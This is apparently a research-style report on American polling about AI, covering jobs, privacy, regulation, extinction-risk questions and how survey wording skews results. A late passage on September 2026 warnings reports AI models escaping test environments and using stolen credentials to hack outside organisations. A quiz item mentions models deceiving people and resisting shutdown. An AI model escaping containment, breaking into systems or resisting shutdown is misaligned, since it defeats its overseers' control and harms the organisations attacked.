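Every poll included a question about jobs. In March, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, and only 7% expected an increase. In May, YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults from its opt-in panel for CBS News (2026), and 65% expected fewer jobs. Nearly eight in ten respondents to the Bentley-Gallup survey expected the same.

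Fewer people are worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) put the figure at 41%, but its question also covered reduced hours, a much milder outcome.

None of these questions is about how many jobs will go, so someone who expects companies to need 2% fewer office workers gives the same answer as someone who expects hardly any human work to be left. The 70% therefore doesn't show that most Americans believe AI will be powerful.

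Young people were the most pessimistic about jobs in Quinnipiac's poll but the least pessimistic in the CBS News poll. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) expected fewer opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. In the CBS News poll, 57% of people under 30 were pessimistic, the lowest share of the four age groups. CBS News (2026) suggests that this may be because they are more familiar with AI, but Quinnipiac's youngest respondents were also the most familiar with it and were still the most pessimistic.

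The two probability samples, Quinnipiac's and Annenberg's, are probably more accurate than the opt-in panels. Careless respondents in opt-in panels pull results toward a third for each answer on three-way questions and toward half on yes/no questions. This may partly explain the results for under-30s in the CBS News poll. They split 57%, 21% and 22% on jobs, and were the age group closest to 50% on three of four yes/no questions about AI companies' motives. Sincere young people could also have given these answers.

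Privacy worries people more than jobs do. In Annenberg's second round, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security and 6% expected it to help, the worst balance of the thirteen areas surveyed. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure. In an April poll of voters for Fox News, 63% said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

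Electricity bills are another concern. Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community by 65% to 24% in Quinnipiac's March poll. Quinnipiac read the opponents a list of three possible reasons, and 72% picked electricity costs, which comes to about 47% of all adults. The list probably raised these figures, since some people wouldn't have thought of electricity on their own. Opposition is also growing quickly. It rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two rounds, while opinions about AI's overall impact and about regulation barely moved. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the change.

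Medical research is the one area out of Annenberg's thirteen where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%.

Someone can hold most of these worries without believing that intelligence is powerful. A data center uses the same amount of electricity regardless of how intelligent its model is, and a company can leak personal data with ordinary software. The polls therefore show that many people expect harm from AI, but not whether they expect the harm to come from its intelligence.

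In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, respondents were asked whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose people, 33% chose autonomous AI, 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

The 33% leaves out people who fear autonomous AI but chose human misuse, because respondents could pick only one. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Choosing human misuse also doesn't mean that someone thinks little of AI's abilities. A respondent who chose it may have been thinking of phone scams, or of terrorists who use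 AI to design a virus, and only the second would require a very capable system.

### Stop, slow down or carry on

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 63% said so and 2% said it was advancing too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said "too quickly" in late September, when the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked a probability sample of 2,140 adults a similar question. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

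What people want done about AI depends on the options they are given. Quinnipiac's September poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News similarly summarized its own September poll as showing that people want to slow AI, not stop it.

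Support for stopping AI development looks much higher in polls by groups that want stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. But nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a regulator exists and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds agreed with it. A respondent who only wanted a regulator might well have supported the whole bill.

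The AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, ran a more informative test in June with 1,007 likely voters from online panels. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Respondents compared three policies in pairs: no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for anything illegal; mandatory guardrails against extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI that evades human control; and a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than today's systems until research shows it would be safe.

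- Guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.
- Guardrails beat the ban by 66% to 21%.

Either 63% or 21% of voters prefer a ban, depending on the alternatives offered. The 63% mostly reflects how few people want no rules. The 21% is a better estimate of how many want development to stop, and it is not far from Quinnipiac's 30%. But the guardrails option has an unfair advantage, because its description says it would address the dangers that might lead someone to want a ban.

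The same survey suggests that one-sided questions can raise support for AI policies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on its cover that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a single statement that didn't mention costs. Support was lower for policies the institute presented with arguments for and against: 65% for a formal safety review of advanced models, 59% for government safety testing, and 55% for working with other countries on shared standards. These are different policies, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Each of the three had at least twice as many supporters as opponents.

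Who paid for a poll matters more for the size of the majority favoring AI regulation than for whether there is one. University pollsters (Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Rutgers) and news organizations that commission polls (CBS News, NBC News and Fox News) are not campaigns for AI regulation, and they also find large majorities for stricter rules. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In Annenberg's first round, even 43% of the people who expected AI's impact to be "very positive" thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

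Only one of the AI Policy Institute's statements mentions AI that surpasses people. It was that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them, and 82% agreed. People who think such a system would take over the world have good reason to agree, but so do people who think nobody will ever build one, since a ban on building something impossible would do no harm.

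## What people answer when asked about human extinction

People can want strict rules for AI without expecting a catastrophe, so several pollsters have asked directly whether AI might wipe out humanity. The headline figures for Americans range from 27% to 78%, and much of that range comes from differences between the questions.

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults how concerned they were about a threat to human survival. The same month, the London firm Public First asked about the risk of AI destroying humanity in a poll for the news outlet Politico (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). YouGov had asked a similar question for Yahoo a year earlier, and Android Central gives its wording. The lowest figure comes from the magazine The Argument, as reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*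 (Jain, 2026).

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026 | US adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | How large the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 78% see some risk, 63% at least a moderate one |
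| Yahoo/YouGov | October 23–27, 2025 | 1,770 US adults, online | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

### Any risk, concern and likelihood

Almost any of these headlines could have come from the Politico poll alone. Seventeen percent of respondents called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the Russian state news agency, adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives a matching 22% for those two answers combined. The remaining 15% or so didn't answer. An editor could truthfully write that 78%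 of Americans see a risk, that 63% see at least a moderate one, that 37% see at least a significant one, or that 17% think humanity's destruction is almost certain.

The 78% is a poor measure of alarm because it includes people who think the chance is one in a million. The 7% is more informative because it shows that few people rule the possibility out.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous in a different way. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, points out that respondents could take it to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of extinction. Sixty-two percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the two figures were almost the same, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely and 46%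 concerned. The choice between "concerned" and "likely" therefore probably explains little of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and The Argument's 27%.

The phrase "could potentially threaten" probably explains more of it. A machine can threaten human survival without ending it, and "could potentially" makes the statement even easier to accept. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a 2026 poll in which 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Even the liberals' figure is well below Quinnipiac's 73% for all adults. Some of this difference may come from how the pollsters reach people. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents had no opinion, and people who would click "not sure" online may tell a phone interviewer that they are "somewhat concerned".

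Naming a cause of extinction also raises concern, apparently because many people don't think of these dangers until a pollster lists them. In April 2023, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any causes, and 43% were concerned. Later in the same questionnaire, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons, although anyone concerned about one cause of extinction should also be concerned about extinction in general. In a later poll, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" will end the human race, even though that category includes nuclear weapons.

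The Yahoo/YouGov poll and The Argument both asked about likelihood but got 53% and 27%, possibly because "destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct". Android Central's columnist Jerry Hildenbrand, who insists that machinery is not intelligent, would have answered mostly as the majority did. But he believes AI is dangerous without believing it is powerful. He mainly expects scammers and convincing falsehoods to turn society into a "dystopian nightmare", probably without killer robots.

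Many respondents also seem to use "somewhat likely" to mean "possible". In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% called it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. These total 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both likely, though it is hard to see how both could happen. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% thought it likely both that AI will destroy humanity and that it will never surpass human intelligence. Both of those could happen if people used AI to destroy humanity.

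### Dates and samples

YouGov asked 20,810 adults in early April 2023 how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics objected that earlier questions had primed people by mentioning "profound risks to society". YouGov therefore changed the order of the questions, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and asked a new sample a few days later. Again, 46% were concerned, and 10% chose "impossible".

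The share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, in a survey of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) found it rising again after March 2025. The recent growth seems to come mostly from liberals, whose concern rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026. Concern among conservatives hardly changed over the same period, going from 45% to 44%.

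The date of a poll can therefore change the result by ten points or more. Both September polls followed a burst of public warnings from people in the AI industry, which may partly explain why their figures are so much higher than The Argument's in June. Timing can't easily explain why The Argument's figure is lower than Yahoo/YouGov's from the previous October, since concern was rising over that period.

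The Argument interviewed registered voters, who are older on average than adults as a whole. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. But having ten percentage points fewer adults under 30 in a sample, and ten more aged 65 and over, would lower the overall share concerned by only three points. Age therefore can't account for a difference of 26 points, and the most plausible explanation is the wording of the questions.

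In the 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This doesn't support the idea that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. Frequent users were probably younger, and young people were more concerned, so age may account for much of the difference.

### Time horizons, means and medians

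None of the questions in the table, as published, has a time limit, so people who call human extinction from AI likely could expect it within a few years or in a thousand.

People's answers depend on the time limit in the question. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 people from the online panel Prolific about two periods, and used a statistical model to adjust their answers to resemble those of the population. Nine percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for fifty years. Only the time limit differed between these two questions. In the same month, YouGov asked without a time limit, and 44% of its respondents thought AI-caused extinction at least somewhat likely. YouGov's sample and answer options were also different, so the time limit doesn't explain the whole difference between 22% and 44%.

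In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the mean answer was 26%. According to the same report, an estimated 66% had called extinction "not at all likely" in April. The report doesn't give the time limit for the April figure, but it probably comes from the question about the next ten years. The two figures therefore don't show that the public became more alarmed within two months.

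There is little sign that opinion had changed, since the share who worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives was 72% in April and 68% in June. But the June question covered a much longer period and required people to choose a number. A person who thinks the chance is 1% might well choose "not at all likely" from a list of phrases, and 1% was the most common answer in June. The June questionnaire also included a statement, signed by prominent AI researchers, that called the risk of extinction a global priority, which could have raised people's estimates.

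The mean itself was misleading too. The median, which half of the answers are at or below, was only 15%, and an estimated 13% of people would have said exactly zero. To see how this happens, suppose ten people give these answers:

0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 60%, 90%

The ten answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 15%, and the most common answer is 1%. The three highest answers account for 200 of the 260 points. If the person who said 90% had said 30% instead, the mean would drop to 20% and the median would stay at 15%. Seven of the ten people gave an answer below the mean, so "the average American sees a 26% chance of extinction" would describe this group poorly.

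The median describes a typical respondent better, but it shouldn't be taken too literally. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not understand what the percentages they give imply. A 15% chance that everyone dies this century is about the chance of rolling a six on a die. If half the country sincerely believed the chance was at least that high, AI would probably come up often when people are asked what worries them most.

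When Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, the smallest share for any cause on the list. In a YouGov survey the same year, people could express concern about as many causes as they liked, and AI came fifth of nine, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

### Where AI ranks among political issues

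AI ranks even lower among ordinary political issues. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

In these figures, voters who think AI will probably kill everyone are hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. If 27% of voters think extinction likely and 25% think so without naming AI as a top issue, then about 2% think so and do name it. That is roughly 7% of those who think extinction likely. Another 4% of voters name AI but don't think extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding could account for the whole difference. Most voters who name AI must have other reasons, such as jobs or data centers.

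A voter may care a lot about AI and still rank it third, so the headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. But AI also ranks near the bottom in other surveys. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues "facing the country today" from a list of sixteen. One percent put AI first and 3% put it second, while 46% put cost of living in their top two and 29% put political corruption there.

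People give a very different impression when they rate AI on its own. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters think it is at least important for anyone running for president in 2028 to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs.

The warnings of September did not push AI to the top of voters' concerns. Shortly before the midterm elections on November 3, respondents to a survey by the Associated Press and NORC ranked the economy and living costs well above AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten people who voted named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten voters for all other issues combined,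 so AI may have gained a few points since June, but it can't have come close to the economy.

### Shallow beliefs, or nothing to vote for

People may not believe what they tell pollsters about extinction. Rethink Priorities worried that its questions might produce "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when asked. The contradictory answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll fit this explanation, as do the low level of everyday worry in 2023 and the finding that people fear AI more than they fear the end of humanity in general. Rethink Priorities also found that expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly linked to worry about AI than expecting extinction was.

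Other evidence suggests that people do hold these beliefs, though many may hold them loosely. YouGov got the same 46% after it changed the order of the questions and added a way to reject the whole idea. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, people who thought extinction within fifty years more likely were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, after adjusting for age, party and other characteristics. When Public First asked Americans to choose, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue. In the same poll, 43% accepted falling behind other countries for the sake of safety, while 37% preferred to take risks for the sake of American leadership.

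Alternatively, people may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous but see no way to vote on it. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times, voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. When a Fox News poll in April asked which party would do better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). Many supporters of both parties also share the fear, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk of destruction. A voter who fears extinction therefore has little reason to prefer one party's candidate to the other's.

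People take sides when there is something concrete to oppose. In the Echelon poll, 62% of likely voters opposed an AI data center in their own community, including 44% who strongly opposed it. After reading and rating a series of claims about data centers, including six arguments in favor, 58% were still opposed. The same people almost never named AI as a top issue, so a low ranking doesn't prove that an opinion is weak.

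Still, the lack of a party to vote for explains how people vote better than how they rank issues. Echelon asked only what the biggest issue was, which people can answer without having a candidate in mind. Many named political corruption, although it is not obvious which party would end it.

A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is far off. Echelon asked about issues facing the country "today". The median answer in June 2023 was a 15% chance by 2100. Spread evenly over 77 years, that is about 0.2% a year, or less than 1% during a presidential term. Someone who gave that answer could take the danger seriously and still consider grocery prices more urgent this year. People also expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In a spring poll of 1,099 adult citizens (YouGov, 2026), 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot.

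Jain and a colleague similarly argue that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls showed that ending Roe v. Wade would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. If Jain is right, AI could become a leading issue very quickly after a disaster or a wave of layoffs. The warnings of September 2026 evidently did not make it one, even though they came from people who build AI and about half of Americans thought they were sincere.

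## How awareness of AI and its risks has spread since 2015

Far more Americans have heard about AI than in 2015, according to surveys that have repeated the same questions. Concern about AI jumped between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, but among adults as a whole it has hardly risen since, even though people have kept hearing more. Pollsters need to repeat questions to find out whether news about AI changes people's minds, but Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable data is rare because most surveys cover a single point in time.

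### From 2015 to the first weeks of ChatGPT

The longest comparison comes from the Monmouth University Poll (2023). Its interviewers phoned 805 adults in late January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and repeated questions they had asked 1,005 adults in spring 2015. Of the 2023 respondents, 60% had already heard of chatbots like ChatGPT.

| Percentage of adults who | 2015 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
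| had heard the term "artificial intelligence" | 70 | 91 |
| had heard a lot about recent developments in AI | 12 | 35 |
| expected more harm than good for society | 42 | 41 |
| expected more good than harm | 11 | 9 |
| expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy | 72 | 73 |
| were worried about a threat to the human race's existence | 44 | 55 |

The share of people who had heard a lot about AI nearly tripled, but the shares expecting more harm or more good barely changed. When the firm Cambridge Reports asked the question in 1987, 39% expected more harm, almost the same as in both later polls. The share expecting more good was 20% in 1987 and has since fallen by about half.

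Worry about human survival rose by 11 points between the 2015 and 2023 polls. The margin of error was 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, so the margin for the difference between the two separate polls is √(3.1² + 5.7²), or about 6.5 points. The 2015 figure ignores the effect of weighting, but correcting for that would still leave the combined margin below 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

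The spread of awareness does not by itself explain why people became more worried about AI. In 2015 the Monmouth University Poll found that 44% of those who had heard a lot about AI were worried about human survival, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. In 2023 these groups made up 35%, 52% and 13% of respondents. If each group had kept its 2015 level of worry, the overall share would have been 0.35 × 44 + 0.52 × 42 + 0.13 × 47, or about 43%. The actual share was 55%, so worry must have risen among people who had heard the same amount about AI. Perhaps the news had become more alarming, or chatbots had made thinking machines seem less remote.

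In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford. The survey covered 2,387 people, from whom they selected a sample of 2,000 that resembled the country in age, race, education and other respects, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). Forty-one percent supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. People were less hopeful about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Thirty-four percent expected it to be bad for humanity and 26% expected it to be good. The 34% included 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction.

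Zhang and Dafoe's survey shows that many Americans already distrusted very capable AI over four years before ChatGPT, though a single survey can't show a trend. The dangers respondents considered most pressing were more ordinary ones that come from people using AI: surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and the loss of private data.

### Concern since 2022

Pew regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the answers by age. The table shows these answers alongside Gottfried and colleagues' figures for the share of adults who said they had heard "a lot" about AI. All figures are percentages.

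| Year | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned than excited, all adults | Under 30 | Ages 50 to 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 26 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 33 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 40 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 47 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

In 2021, 37% were more concerned, though Pew worded the question differently that year. Pew also dropped a short introduction from the awareness question in 2026, so the last change in that column is less certain than the others.

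The result for the question about concern was almost the same in 2021 and 2022, then rose by 14 points. The survey dates listed by Pew Research Center (2026) place the increase between mid-December 2022 and the beginning of August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about two weeks before the start of that period. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

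In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Pew's figure was 50% before the statement and 52% after it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and rose by 13 among people under 30. Work may be one reason for the rise, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. McClain and Park's figures also cast doubt on a 2023 YouGov poll in which young adults were twice as likely as the oldest to be concerned about AI ending humanity. In Pew's survey that summer, younger people were less concerned than older people, and in Monmouth's poll that January, 46% of people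 under 35 were worried about human survival, compared with 61% of those 55 and over. Pew and Monmouth used probability samples, while YouGov uses an opt-in panel.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), by contrast, reports that the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The trend therefore depends on the starting year, with a steep rise since 2025 but almost no change since 2023. Among people under 30, the share rose over both periods, from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

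Research!America, a group that promotes medical research, asks people to choose between two statements: that AI has tremendous potential to improve their lives, or that it presents significant risks to their quality of life, such as job loss and loss of privacy. Its report *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) shows that the share choosing the benefits fell from about 52% to 43% between 2020 and 2026, while the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% to 49%. As in Quinnipiac's polls, part of the change may come from people who used to be unsure. The charts date the first poll to 2020, but a note under one of them gives August 2023. If the note is right, the whole change came after the jump that Pew measured. A margin of error can't be calculated because the sample sizes aren't given.

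### Why a change after an event may have another cause

The 14-point jump in Pew's series followed the release of ChatGPT, but it also followed several developments in the first half of 2023. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March. Two open letters made headlines, and millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. With one poll before these events and one after, we can't tell how much each contributed.

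Long gaps between polls also make it hard to tell when opinion changed. Monmouth's second poll came two months after ChatGPT's release, but worry about human survival could have risen at any time in the eight years since the first. Companies and politicians have more reason to talk about the dangers of AI when voters are already worried, so public worry can lead to such talk as well as result from it.

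Better evidence would come from interviewing the same people shortly before and after an event, then comparing those who had heard about it with those who had not. If only those who had heard about it changed their minds, the event would be a more likely cause. But people who were becoming worried for other reasons might have been more likely to notice the news. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing a warning to a randomly chosen half of their sample, but they can't do that with an event that everyone hears about.

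### Hearing about AI and knowing about it

By February 2026, 96% of adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues said they had heard at least a little about AI, though people can hear of something and know very little about it. 29% named chatbots as the first technology that comes to mind when they think of AI, and 8% named robots or science fiction.

Some pollsters ask people to rate their own knowledge instead. In Gallup's survey, the share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Negative views also became more common between 2025 and 2026. Research!America attributes the growing sense of risk to people learning more, but its post includes no measure of what they know.

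The increase in self-rated knowledge is too small to explain Gallup's result by itself. Even if everyone who feels knowledgeable expected more harm than good, and nobody else did, a six-point rise in the share who feel knowledgeable would add only six points to the share of pessimists, which rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026. If the knowledgeable were 20 points more pessimistic than everyone else, still a large gap, it would add only about one point. People can also become more worried without feeling better informed. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) compares two Morning Consult polls and finds that Americans became significantly more wary of AI between 2021 and 2023, while their knowledge of it stayed the same.

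Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll, commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, that tested people's knowledge directly. The firm interviewed 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents went through a list of abilities and said whether AI already has each one, will gain it within a certain number of years, or never will. The firm scored each person out of 16. Twenty-four percent scored 12 or more, 61% 8 to 11, and 15% 7 or less.

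Many people knew that AI can translate and recommend films, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half answered correctly on whether AI can deceive people, and fewer on whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. The correct answers to these two questions are also the easiest to dispute. Researchers had seen models resist shutdown mainly in tests designed to provoke it, and someone who thinks software has no intentions may deny that it can deceive.

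The poll's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and published its statement against superintelligence within weeks of this poll. A high score partly measures agreement with the institute's view of what AI can already do, so it is not surprising that high scorers were also more worried. Among high scorers, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But high scorers also saw more promise in AI, with 91% calling curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts, compared with 68% of low scorers.

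Some low scorers may not have been reading the questions. Between 48% and 52% of low scorers called each of the six listed risks of superhuman AI a good reason not to develop it, roughly as expected if many were answering carelessly. People who click at random also do badly on a knowledge test, so the comparison may exaggerate how much knowledge matters.

People's ratings of their own knowledge poorly predicted their scores. "Basic" was the most common self-rating among high, moderate and low scorers. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge had views closer to those of low scorers. Unrestricted development of advanced AI had the support of 46% of these self-described experts and 39% of low scorers. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that people who scored higher wanted tighter safeguards,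 but does not mention that self-described experts were more open to unrestricted development. Gallup's six-point rise could therefore reflect confidence gained from using chatbots rather than greater knowledge of what AI can do.

### The warnings of September 2026

Every poll in the Pew and Monmouth series predates the most prominent warnings so far. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread on the social network X. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. "Do not underestimate the power of this technology," Coxon wrote, and predicted that AI systems could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources. Coxon added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million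 people saw the posts.

Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that one of Coxon's complaints is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence first because it believes it is the only responsible AI company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company has no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

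The heads of both companies followed within days. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. That weekend, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that AI development should go slower than it could, but not stop, and that companies should coordinate on safety before governments pass laws. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports both statements. On September 23, the two men urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). Altman attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI the same day.

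Amodei could cite real incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing, and in August Meta reported a similar case. *More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026) reports that in late September a researcher linked a swarm of agents, at least two of them from OpenAI, to the hacking of a government agency. That week, Bill Gates was preparing to argue on television that poorly controlled AI could kill a billion people or more. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models that week, both on the same day.

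People who accept that these break-ins happened disagree about what they prove. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, attributes the Hugging Face break-in to negligence rather than to a super-capable AI. Someone who agrees with them could come to fear AI companies more without believing more strongly that intelligence is powerful.

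Others questioned the companies' motives. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had political goals before the midterm elections. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of existential risk distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

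The Politico poll began the day after Amodei's warning, and Quinnipiac published its question about human survival on September 30. Neither result alone shows whether the warnings made people more worried. Polls taken before and after the warnings suggest that opinion was stable. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected more harm than good from AI hardly changed between March and September. The share of Americans who said AI was developing too fast was also nearly the same in one pollster's February survey and another's late September survey. But the polls in each pair were about half a year apart, so worry could also have fallen over the summer and risen again in September.

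## How capable the public and experts think AI is and will become

Worry about AI has hardly grown since 2023, but Americans now rate its abilities slightly higher. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked whether AI does certain tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the change went to "about as well" and very little to "better". The share saying "better" grew only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%. Americans still rate AI below humans on every task Gallup asked about in both years.

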